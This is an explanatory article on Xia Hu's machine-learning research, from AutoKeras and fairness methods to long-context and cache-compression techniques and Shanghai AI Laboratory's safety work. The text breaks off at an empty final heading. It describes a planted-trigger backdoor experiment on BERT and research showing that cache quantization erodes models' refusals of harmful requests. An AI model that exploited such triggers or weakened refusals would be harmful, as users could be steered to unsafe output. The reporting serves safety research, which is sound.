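# Xia Hu's research on trustworthy AI, from Rice University to Shanghai AI Laboratory

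## Automated, explainable and fair machine learning in Texas, to 2022

Xia Hu (胡侠), also known as Ben Hu, is a computer scientist at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that develops large AI models and studies their risks. He spent most of his career in the United States, where his university group worked on machine learning that non-specialists could run and that people could inspect for errors and bias. His 2026 papers concern severe risks from much more capable systems. He has moved from the older academic study of trustworthy machine learning to this newer kind of safety research, at a laboratory that also builds the models.

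Hu's Rice University homepage lists bachelor's and master's degrees from Beihang University in Beijing, a doctorate from Arizona State University under Huan Liu, and postdoctoral work at Arizona State and the Phoenix veterans' health system. He then joined Texas A&M University. He was an assistant professor there in April 2019, when Texas A&M Engineering's *Machine learning meets finance* (2019) announced a J.P. Morgan grant for a system that explains how a machine reaches its decisions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also funded the group through its explainable-AI programme. In 2021 he moved to Rice, in Houston, at first as an associate professor, according to his author page at the publisher Manning, *Xia Hu*. He later became a full professor and director of Rice's data science centre. He also co-founded a company, AIPOW, and was its chief scientist.

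Hu was in Shanghai by 8 January 2026, when Hefei University of Technology's guest lecture notice, *学术报告* (2026), introduced him as a leading scientist at the laboratory and assistant to its director. The Rice homepage lists a conference chairmanship for 2024, so he probably moved in 2024 or 2025. The laboratory advertises posts for leading scientists, whose duties include identifying the fundamental challenges in a field and defining research problems, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). Other researchers share Hu's name, so his papers can be identified only by their affiliations and co-authors. He is usually the last author on the Texas papers, a position that computer scientists tend to reserve for the head of the group.

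Almost all of this work concerns neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, for example a probability for each of ten labels. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over many passes through labelled examples to reduce the error.

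A trained neural network may have millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule that a programmer wrote. The values in its middle layers are almost as hard to interpret. The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes single units that respond to both human and animal faces, and objects that many units represent together. An engineer can therefore see every number in the network without knowing why it rejected a loan application.

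### AutoKeras

Before training a neural network, someone has to choose its architecture, which includes the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them. In *Auto-Keras*, Jin, Song and Hu (2018) aimed to automate this choice for people without the experience to make it. The obvious method is to train many architectures and keep the best. The total training time is then the number of architectures multiplied by the average time to train one, and Auto-Keras reduces both.

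It saves training time through network morphism, which changes a network's architecture without changing what it computes. The four permitted changes are inserting a layer, widening a layer, and two ways of adding a connection that skips over layers. For instance, an inserted layer can start with weights that pass its input through unchanged. The enlarged network keeps what the original learned and needs only a few more passes through the data. Widening a layer changes the size of its output, so every layer that receives this output must change as well. Jin and colleagues wrote rules that track these effects through the whole network.

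To save on the number of trials, the program needs a forecast for architectures that it has not trained yet. The forecast rests on resemblance, which Jin and colleagues measure by counting the edits that turn one network into another:

d(a, b) = D_layers(a, b) + λ · D_skips(a, b)

Inserting a layer adds 1 to the distance. Widening a layer adds the difference in width divided by the larger width, so going from 64 units to 128 adds 0.5. The distance between a network of three 64-unit layers and one with four layers of 64, 128, 128 and 64 units is therefore 1.5. The second term, weighted by λ, compares where the skip connections start and how many layers they jump. The formula is an approximation because finding the true minimum number of edits is intractable for large networks.

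A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from the values at nearby ones, then turns distances into forecasts. For each candidate it gives an expected error μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain the forecast is. The program picks the candidate with the lowest value of

μ − βσ

so a candidate can win because similar networks did well, or because the program has tried nothing similar. The constant β sets the balance between the two. The program trains the winner, adds its measured error to the record, refits the forecast and begins again. This loop is Bayesian optimisation. Since morphism only ever enlarges a network, the search also returns to small early networks and grows them in other directions.

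Jin and colleagues gave each method 12 hours on a single graphics card. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Auto-Keras reached an error rate of 11.44%, against 16.86% for random search and 12.30% for NASBOT, the strongest rival. The lead over NASBOT is less than one percentage point, on the only dataset on which the two were compared. On handwritten digits, Auto-Keras reached 0.55%, against 1.07% for SEAS, an earlier search by morphism. Removing Bayesian optimisation raised the CIFAR-10 error to 13.84%, and removing morphism raised it to 12.90%. The released software got the CIFAR-10 error down to 3.60%, but it started from several hand-designed architectures and used better training schedules, and Jin and colleagues do not count the figure as comparable. The lower error suggests that a good part of the accuracy users obtained still came from human design.

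Users probably noticed the software's convenience most. It needs as few as three lines of code and runs on the user's own machine, without cloud fees or the need to give data to a provider. Hu calls it the most used automated deep-learning system on GitHub, with over 8,000 stars. It was also used outside computer science. *Estimating dynamical parameters of two interacting galaxies using Deep Learning*, a 2021 astronomy paper, used it to build networks that estimate physical quantities from images.

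### Explanation and faithfulness

The group's other main line of work was on understanding neural networks, which AutoKeras had not made easier. Mengnan Du, then at Texas A&M, carried this work forward as first author of a series of papers. In their survey, Du and colleagues sort explanation methods by when the explanation becomes available. A model with built-in ("intrinsic") interpretability has a structure that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Its explanation is exact, but the model may be less accurate. An after-the-fact ("post-hoc") method uses a second procedure to explain an opaque model without changing it, so the model stays as accurate as before but the explanation is only an approximation.

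The survey also separates explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single prediction. One whole-model method shuffles the values of one input across a test set and measures how far accuracy falls, which shows how much the model depends on that input overall. Another generates the image that most strongly activates a given unit, to show what that unit responds to. An applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down needs an explanation of a single prediction, which neither method provides.

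Du and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position the review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) summarises, reserves "interpretability" for models with a readable structure and "explainability" for after-the-fact accounts of black boxes. The distinction matters because only a readable model guarantees that the explanation and the decision come from the same computation. Hu's group worked mostly on after-the-fact explanations, which lack this guarantee.

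Occlusion, perhaps the simplest way to attribute a model's score to its inputs, replaces one input at a time with a reference value and records the drop in the score. It can miss important inputs when one can substitute for another. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants between 0 and 1 and requires either a good salary or large savings. An applicant with both, and a clean repayment record, scores 0.90. Replacing her repayment record lowers the score to 0.50, so occlusion assigns the record a contribution of 0.40. Replacing her postcode lowers the score by 0.02. Replacing only her salary or only her savings changes nothing, because the other still meets the requirement, but replacing both lowers the score to 0.20. Occlusion's explanation therefore misses the model's most important requirement. A loan officer would still find it sensible, because it suggests that the bank trusted a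 reliable borrower and that her money played no part.

Because of this gap, Du and colleagues ask for explanations that are faithful to the model as well as sensible to people. They also point out that some methods fit a weighted sum to the model's scores on many slight variations of an input, and that this sum misdescribes the model where its behaviour changes sharply nearby. The variations can also mislead, since a green patch meant to remove evidence for one thing in a photograph may add evidence for "grass". When an explanation looks strange, a researcher often cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. In 2018 the survey treated measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

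These methods are from an older generation, but engineers still use them. For example, *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) uses LIME, the best-known method of the weighted-sum type. Research on large language models has shifted towards the models' internal features, where faithful explanation is still difficult.

### Shortcut learning

In one of the survey's examples of a useful explanation, a readable model of pneumonia patients contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the records because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered their risk. In shortcut learning, a closely related failure, a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere.

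Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for shortcut learning in BERT, a language model that is small by present standards. One of their tasks was FEVER, in which the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. A trained BERT classified 85.10% of ordinary test cases correctly, but 54.01% on a second test set built so that the telltale words appear with both "support" and "refute".

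To find the cause, Du and colleagues first ranked the words in the training data by how strongly they are associated with a particular label. The top 5% were mostly negations, numbers, punctuation and common function words. They then used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one of the two most influential words belonged to that top 5% in 51.3% of training examples. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the most influential word was in the claim rather than the evidence for more than 99% of the examples labelled "support" or "refute". The attribution cannot quite establish that the model ignores the evidence, because Du and colleagues applied the method only to the last part of the network, where BERT has already mixed information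 from the whole input into each word's representation. The fall in accuracy on the second test set is firmer evidence.

Their remedy, LTGR, gives every training example a shortcut score b between 0 and 1. The score is high when the most influential words come from the top 5%, and when the model's attributions after one pass through the data resemble those at the end of training, since models tend to learn shortcuts first. A second copy of the model then trains partly on the first copy's predictions, with each probability raised to the power 1 − b and the results rescaled to sum to one. A score of 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, while a score of 1 turns a 90% prediction of "refute" into one third for each label, so the second model benefits less from using the shortcut.

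Accuracy on the altered FEVER set rose from 54.01% to 57.88%, with no loss on the ordinary set, but the gap between the two sets was still more than 27 points. In an experiment closer to a security problem, Du and colleagues planted a rare quotation mark in 10% of the training examples with the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The resulting model gave that label to every test case that contained the mark. After LTGR, it classified 30.45% of the contradictions correctly, up from none, so an attacker who planted such a trigger would still have succeeded most of the time.

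### Fairness

A person's race or sex can act as a shortcut too, even when the data do not record it. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, point out that a postcode or surname can stand in for race, and they use attribution to find such inputs: if surname and postcode contribute most to a loan decision, the model probably discriminates. Whether it does so by a given standard depends on the measure. Demographic parity compares how often two groups receive the favourable outcome:

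P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) / P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

Here ŷ = 1 is the favourable prediction, z = 0 the disadvantaged group and z = 1 the advantaged one. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common threshold for acceptability is 0.8. If a bank approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6 and the bank fails. Equality of opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable outcome, those with y = 1:

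P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1, y = 1)

The ideal value is 0. The two measures can conflict. In the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the true labels have a parity ratio of only 0.386 between women and men, so a perfect predictor would satisfy equality of opportunity but fall far short of demographic parity.

Du and colleagues tested four existing debiasing methods on these data. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, and optimised pre-processing edits the data themselves. The prejudice remover adds a fairness penalty during training. Calibrated odds adjusts the finished model's outputs.

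| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity (ideal 1) | Equality of opportunity (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.347 | −0.094 |
| Reweighting | 0.832 | 0.654 | −0.106 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.778 | 0.573 | −0.107 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.005 |
| Calibrated odds | 0.804 | 0.546 | 0.148 |

The untreated network had a lower parity ratio than its training data, so training had amplified the disparity. Every method reduced accuracy here, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Reweighting nearly doubled the parity ratio but made equality of opportunity slightly worse, and calibrated odds reversed the gap in equality of opportunity so that it favoured women. The prejudice remover did best on both measures and reduced accuracy by 1.9 points.

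Two years later, the group introduced its own method in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). Earlier methods often tried to remove group information from a network's internal representation, which is difficult and can also destroy useful information. Du and colleagues leave the representation alone and retrain only the last layers, which turn it into a decision. They first train a network in the ordinary way and freeze its early layers. They then take two people with the same correct label but from different groups, and average both their internal representations and the probabilities that the first network gave them. The last layers learn to produce the averaged probability from the averaged representation. A blend of a man and a woman who both earn over $50,000 carries little information about sex, so sex becomes a poor predictor of the answer.

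The pairing requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and real datasets often lack this information. Du and colleagues guess each person's group by training another network to be more biased and then sorting people by its confidence, because among those with the favourable label, its confidence tends to be highest for the advantaged group.

They tried the method on medical survey data, where the model predicts who will make heavy use of health care and the groups are white and non-white patients. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, from 0.862 to 0.839, while demographic parity rose from 0.866 to 0.964 (the paper also prints 0.936 for the same model, perhaps a transposition). The untreated network had already passed the usual 0.8 threshold for demographic parity, and the paper's other measure, equalised odds, is more informative. It adds the gap between the groups in false positives to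 the gap in equality of opportunity. It moved from −0.210 to −0.099, so the method roughly halved that disparity. When Du and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the figure still improved to −0.163, about two-fifths of the full effect, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. They explain that some random pairs do include people from both groups, but the result also means that the guessed group labels account for only part of the improvement.

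This method and LTGR both start from a trained model with a known fault, soften its predictions where the fault is likely to appear, and train a replacement on the softened predictions. Neither removes the underlying information. After neutralisation, the early layers still encode race or sex as they did before, so new final layers trained in the ordinary way on the same representation could learn to use that information again.

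## Language models in practice: data, long texts and memory, 2023 to 2025

Most of the methods from Hu's Texas years assume a network that does one task, such as checking claims or scoring loan applicants. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it common to use one very large model for many tasks by describing each task in words. Within months Hu's group, by then at Rice, was writing guides to such models. The group then worked on making them run more efficiently and handle longer texts.

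A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. Developers train the model first on a huge body of text, then on sample instructions with good answers and on human ratings, so that it follows requests instead of just continuing them. Users can then describe a new task in the input, or prompt, perhaps with a few examples, instead of retraining the model.

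### When to use a large model

The older method is fine-tuning, in which an engineer takes a smaller language model, such as BERT, and trains it further on labelled examples of a single task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice*, a survey with Hu as last author. They drew the line between them at 20 billion weights, because few university laboratories could fine-tune a larger model.

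They recommend an LLM where labelled examples are scarce, where users' inputs differ from the training data, or where the task calls for writing, broad factual knowledge or reasoning. A fine-tuned model is better for a well-defined task with plenty of labelled examples, and wherever answers must be fast or cheap. A large GPT model took 0.21 seconds to score one passage against one search query, which is too slow for a web search engine. An LLM that works from a prompt also can't learn shortcuts from a task dataset, because it isn't trained on one. It can still pick up some from the prompt. GPT-3, for example, tended to favour answers that were frequent among the prompt's examples or appeared in a particular position there.

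Later models have made several of these judgements out of date, though the advice on cost and speed has aged better. The survey treats LLMs' ability with images as largely unexplored, warns that they make mistakes in basic arithmetic, and presents it as impressive that GPT-4 solved 25% of the programming puzzles from the site LeetCode. General models now routinely accept images, and the leading models of 2026 prove open mathematical conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The survey also reports that the best LLM was only slightly better than chance at detecting toxic comments, but that result came from models older than GPT-4.

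Yang and colleagues discuss safety briefly, covering false statements, harmful content and leaks of private data. They want safety to be part of model-building from the start. They also mention aligning superhuman systems as something to prepare for, though it is "currently beyond our demands".

### Data-centric AI

AutoKeras holds the dataset fixed and searches for a better model. Data-centric AI does roughly the reverse. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a framework for developing, iterating and maintaining the data for AI systems. Their survey, again with Hu as last author, divides the work as an earlier paper by the same group, *Data-centric AI* (2023), had done:

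- Training data development means collecting, labelling and cleaning the examples from which a model learns, removing those that add little, and creating variations of the rest.
- Inference data development concerns what a finished model receives. It includes test sets, some of them deliberately unlike the training data, and the wording of prompts.
- Data maintenance keeps data accurate and accessible as circumstances change.

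Zha and colleagues argue that neglecting data quality causes "data cascades", which lower accuracy and leave persistent bias. With the pneumonia records, for instance, a more accurate model would have learned the misleading rule about asthma more exactly. Correcting the rule required changing the data, for example by adding a record of each patient's treatment.

Their main evidence from LLMs is weaker. They point out that GPT-3's architecture differs little from GPT-2's, while its developers collected a much larger high-quality dataset. But GPT-3 also has far more weights than GPT-2 (175 billion versus 1.5 billion, according to Yang and colleagues), so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data. Hu's group in Shanghai later used data selection to train AgentDoG 1.5, a model that checks the actions of AI agents.

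### Self-Extend

The group's two main technical contributions to LLMs both change a step called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier token by comparing the newest token's query with that earlier token's key, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. In "the vase fell off the shelf and it broke", the query for "it" should match the key for "vase", so that the value for "vase" dominates the average.

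Word order enters through the scores. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text, and the score then depends on the distance between two tokens, m − n, but not on m or n separately. Meta trained Llama-2 on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, so no distance above 4,095 ever occurred in training. Jin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, argue that these unfamiliar distances, more than any inability to understand long texts, make a model fail beyond its training length. (The first author, Hongye Jin, is not the Jin of Auto-Keras.)

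Their method, Self-Extend, replaces unfamiliar distances with familiar ones and needs no further training. It leaves distances exact within a window of w neighbouring tokens, where word order matters most. Beyond the window it divides each position by a group size G and drops the remainder, so that G adjacent tokens share one position. The distance becomes

⌊m/G⌋ − ⌊n/G⌋ + w − ⌊w/G⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last two terms make the grouped distances start where the exact ones end. Take a model with a training length of 7, a window of 4 and groups of 2. In a text of ten tokens, the last token, at position 9, has these distances from itself and the tokens before it:

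| True distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

For the first token, at position 0, the formula gives 4 − 0 + 4 − 2 = 6, the largest distance that occurred in training. In general, the method extends a training length of L to (L − w) · G + w, which here is (7 − 4) · 2 + 4 = 10.

The practical limit is lower, because a model is trained on few examples of its longest distances. In a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, a distance of 2,048 occurs 2,048 times and a distance of 4,095 only once. Larger groups avoid these rare distances but represent the order of the text less precisely, so a user has to choose a group size that balances the two.

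Jin and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On books, Llama-2's perplexity was 9.2 at 4,096 tokens and above 1,000 at 6,144. With Self-Extend, it was still 9.3 at 16,384. But low perplexity does not prove that a model uses the whole text. Mistral-7B, with an attention window that slides along the text, also stayed near 9.3, but it could not retrieve a five-digit number from outside that window. With Self-Extend, it retrieved the number every time, in texts of up to 24,000 tokens.

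The results on real documents were more mixed. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, extending Llama-2-7B-chat to 16,000 tokens raised its score on HotpotQA, where the answer draws on several documents, from 25.4 to 34.3. On 2WikiMQA, a similar test, the score fell from 32.8 to 30.2. MistralLite, a version of Mistral fine-tuned for long texts, beat Mistral with Self-Extend on most of the LongBench tasks, but its training data had included several of them. Scores on short tasks barely changed. The method adds computation, since a simple implementation calculates attention twice.

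### KIVI

Longer texts also need more memory. Each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier ones, and software stores these in a key-value cache so that it need not compute them again. The cache therefore grows with every token. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, a key and a value contain 4,096 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes (16 bits). One token thus adds

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

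or half a megabyte, and a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. A server that answers many users at once needs this for each of them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, with Hu as last author, cite a model of 175 billion weights that needs 1.2 terabytes of cache for 512 simultaneous requests, 3.8 times the size of the model itself. The cache also slows the model down, because the processor must load all of it for every new token.

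KIVI stores most of these numbers in 2 bits instead of 16, a form of compression known as quantization. Two bits can represent four levels. The program takes a group of numbers and rounds each to the nearest of four evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest. The spacing is

(max − min) / (2² − 1)

The accuracy depends on which numbers share a group. In the keys, a few channels (fixed places in the list of numbers) hold very large values for every token. Suppose one token's key contains −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.2. If these form one group, the spacing is 3.1 and the first three numbers all become −0.1. If each channel instead forms its own group across many tokens, the large channel might run from 8.9 to 9.5 and an ordinary one from −0.1 to 0.5, so the spacing in both is only 0.2. KIVI therefore compresses keys per channel. In Llama-2-13B, grouping them per token made the error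 in the attention scores about five times as large.

The values have no such outlying channels, and rounding distorts them about equally whether they are grouped per channel or per token. But grouping them per channel made the error in attention's output about 14 times as large, because that output is an average in which a few tokens carry most of the weight. Errors in the other tokens hardly matter when each token has its own groups, but in a shared group an extreme value in an unimportant token can make the rounding coarser for an important one.

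Since tokens arrive one at a time, a channel's group is not complete until enough of them have accumulated. KIVI leaves up to 128 recent tokens uncompressed and rounds older ones in groups of 32. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the design on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the scores for Llama-2-13B:

| Cache | CoQA | GSM8K |
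|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 66.37 | 22.67 |
| 2-bit, keys and values per token | 52.93 | 4.55 |
| 2-bit, keys and values per channel | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| 2-bit, keys per channel, values per token | 63.53 | 12.21 |
| KIVI, 2-bit (recent tokens uncompressed) | 66.23 | 20.77 |

The uncompressed recent tokens account for more than half of the recovery in mathematics. A loss of 1.9 points remains here, and one of 2.4 points remains for Mistral-7B. Falcon-7B, which has an unusually small cache by design, needed 4 bits to keep its accuracy.

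Going from 16 bits to 2 makes the stored numbers eight times smaller, but the cache as a whole shrinks by less because each group of 32 numbers also needs a record of its minimum and its spacing. If these take 16 bits each, they add one bit per number, and the cache shrinks by a factor of 16/3, or about 5.3. The model's weights do not shrink, and peak memory for Llama-2-7B, weights included, fell by a factor of 2.6. On a single 80-gigabyte processor, this made room for up to four times as many simultaneous requests and raised total output per second by a factor of 2.35 to 3.47. That total covers all users, so one person's answer does not necessarily arrive three times sooner.

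Hu said in his January 2026 talk at Hefei University of Technology that both methods rely on LLMs being robust to the noise that imprecise computation introduces. Self-Extend uses imprecise positions for distant words, and KIVI reduces the precision of the stored numbers. In his abstract, he reported a context at least eight times longer, eightfold memory efficiency and a 3.5-fold speedup "without sacrificing performance". That last phrase is too strong given the losses in mathematics, and the eightfold memory figure applies only to the stored numbers. The eightfold context matches a perplexity test on Llama-2, but trials of that model on real documents stopped at about 25,000 tokens, or six times its training length. Hu stressed the application to healthcare, where a chatbot that retrieves information from long medical texts may invent fewer answers.

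### Compression and refusals

Compressing the KV cache can weaken a model's safety with little effect on ordinary quality measures. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models on harmful requests and counted how many refusals turned into compliance after compression. With simple per-token rounding to 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B was safe down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits, so no single setting was safe for every model.

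Xu and colleagues trace the problem largely to a few channels with very large values, which can make the rounding too coarse to preserve the small part of the model's internal numbers that refusal depends on. At 4 bits, compressing the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine main models. KIVI's treatment of keys should therefore help, and it did in some models. At 2 bits, it prevented 96.8% of Gemma-2's lost refusals, but only 22.5% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. A more targeted repair, leaving the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits, cut the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

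The result can depend on how researchers detect refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) cites a test of cache compression on Qwen2.5-3B in which a keyword search found fewer refusals after compression, but a trained classifier did not. Xu and colleagues used a classifier and checked it against human judges, so their figures are less open to this objection.

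The evidence on compressing a model's weights, a separate technique, is also divided. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every method it tested reduced safety, whereas *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that trustworthiness fell by less than 2% for Qwen2.5 models with more than 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who compresses a model would be wise to retest its refusals at the chosen setting.

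### Former students

Some of Hu's former doctoral students kept working on explanation and shortcut learning. Mengnan Du, who was first author on most of the Texas papers on these subjects, now leads a trustworthy machine learning laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to the profile *Mengnan Du*. His previous university, the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists him as head of a project, running until September 2027, on detecting and reducing shortcut learning. Ninghao Liu, who finished his doctorate under Hu in 2021, works on explainability at Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

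Both co-wrote the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), but Hu did not. The survey separates fine-tuned models, to which the older attribution methods still apply, from models that work from prompts. For prompted models, researchers also want to know how a model uses what it learned from its original training text, and how later training produces its behaviour in conversation.

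Some of the older explanation methods are impractical for large language models. SHAP, for example, measures an input's contribution across combinations of the other inputs, so it would have caught the bank's "salary or savings" requirement that occlusion missed. But a 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of words, and an exact calculation runs the model on each one. Approximations need fewer runs, though each still takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of weights. On the other hand, an LLM can explain its reasoning in plain language, which Zhao and colleagues count as an opportunity, although the explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

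Du and Liu have since turned to studying how the models work internally. With others, they wrote *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which covers a method that breaks a model's internal numbers into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. Liu writes that he had long wondered whether explanation research helps anyone, and that LLMs made the doubt worse because many explanation techniques seemed to matter little for these models. His group now focuses on explanations that people can act on.

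## Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety programme in 2024 and 2025

Hu moved to Shanghai AI Laboratory at about the time its safety programme took shape. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, first presented the programme's guiding principle, the AI-45° Law, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). At the 2025 conference, he announced a group of projects called SafeWork. They included SafeWork-R1, a model trained for safety, and a framework for managing severe risks, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. An official of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, cited the AI-45° Law at the same conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier AI safety.

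### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with Zhou as last author, recommends that the safety of AI systems improve at the same rate as their capability. It presents this as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, where the two are equal along a 45-degree diagonal. Below the diagonal, a system can do more than its developers can make safe, while above it safety is ahead of capability, possibly because the developers have given up some useful capability. Two lines below the diagonal mark greater danger, a yellow one for early warning and a red one for unacceptable risk, so a system can fall short of the ideal without being so dangerous that work on it must stop.

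The graph needs one number for safety and one for capability, on comparable scales, and such numbers probably do not exist. A model can refuse every request for a weapon recipe and still deceive its users, or be excellent at mathematics and poor at following instructions. Any single score therefore depends on how much weight each behaviour or skill gets.

Where a model falls relative to the diagonal also depends on how hard the tests are. A model that scores 70 out of 100 on both axes lies on the diagonal. If the testers switch to harder safety questions and its safety score drops to 50, it falls well below the diagonal, although the model itself has not changed. Yang and colleagues offer no way to measure either axis.

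A later conference presentation by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, again with Zhou as last author, comes closest to a reply. Its version of the graph has numerical scores on both axes and shows current development below the diagonal. The scores make the claim more concrete, but the result still depends on the choice of tests. Sun and colleagues also want developers to treat safety as a capability in its own right, which a system keeps learning by defending itself against attacks. They would start with a system verified to be safe and design each update to preserve that safety. By induction, every later version would also be safe. The argument is valid, but it requires verifying each update, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

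### How SafeWork-R1 was trained

The laboratory tried to put the law into practice with SafeWork-R1, a model from July 2025 that takes text and images as input and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba with about 72 billion weights, and trained it further, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a question, a procedure gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

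For a mathematics problem, a simple program can compare the answer with the correct one. Whether an answer is safe or ethical is harder to check, so the developers first trained three verifiers, which are separate models that score answers:

- The safety verifier judges whether a response is harmful, given the text and images that prompted it.
- The value verifier judges whether a response is consistent with ethical norms.
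- The knowledge verifier scores answers to factual and scientific questions, and penalises lucky guesses as well as errors.

To train the knowledge verifier, the developers collected about 120,000 questions from ten disciplines and kept those that Qwen answered inconsistently. Three other models then answered these questions. The developers labelled each answer as right or wrong, and as confident if the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Only answers that were both right and confident served as good examples.

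Wang, who led one of the project's main workstreams, divides the training of the model itself into four stages in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). In the first, the model imitated worked examples of reasoning, most of them written by more capable models. Some of these more capable models could read only text, so for problems with pictures the developers first turned the important visual information into a structured description. They then discarded examples that were repetitive, incoherent or had wrong answers.

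Reinforcement learning on several goals at once came next. The reward was a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · R_visual + w₂ · R_helpful + w₃ · R_format + w₄ · R_task

The four parts reward attention to the relevant details of an image, helpfulness, a clear separation of reasoning from answer, and success at the task, which may mean a correct solution or a safe refusal. The developers gave the parts similar weights so that none would dominate. They had noticed that a model tends to lose what it has learned about safety if it later trains on harder problems, so they trained general ability first, and then safety, values and general ability together. They also reworded harmful requests in many ways so that the model would still recognise them when a user disguised them.

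The third stage encouraged shorter reasoning. Models of this kind often reason through harmful details before refusing a request, so long reasoning can reveal what the final answer withholds. For each general question, the training program sorted the model's attempts by length and split them into two halves. It then adjusted the training signal for each attempt:

- Each attempt in the shorter half gained ½ · α · (average reward of the longer half).
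- Each attempt in the longer half lost ½ · α · (its own reward).

The developers set α to 0.05. If every long attempt was correct and earned a reward of 1, each short attempt gained 0.025 and each long one lost 0.025. If every long attempt failed, the adjustment was zero, so training did not favour brevity on questions the model could not yet answer. In the developers' tests, a model trained this way also did better on safety and values than one trained without the adjustment.

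In the last stage, the model learned to search the web, read what it found and report how confident it was. Rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident. The developers therefore maximised accuracy subject to a condition: U, a measure of how well the model's confidence matches its correctness, should be at least 0.9. A multiplier λ sets how much this condition counts, and after each step it changes to

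λ · exp(β(0.9 − U))

where β controls the speed of the change. While U is below 0.9, λ grows and training puts more emphasis on honest confidence. Once U is above 0.9, λ shrinks and accuracy matters more. On four tests of search, the share of answers that were wrong but confident averaged 8%, down from 43% for the original Qwen model, and accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but 46% of its answers were confident and wrong. The measure of reliability reached only 0.75 on these tests, however, well short of the 0.9 that the developers had aimed for in training.

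### Whether safety and capability rose together

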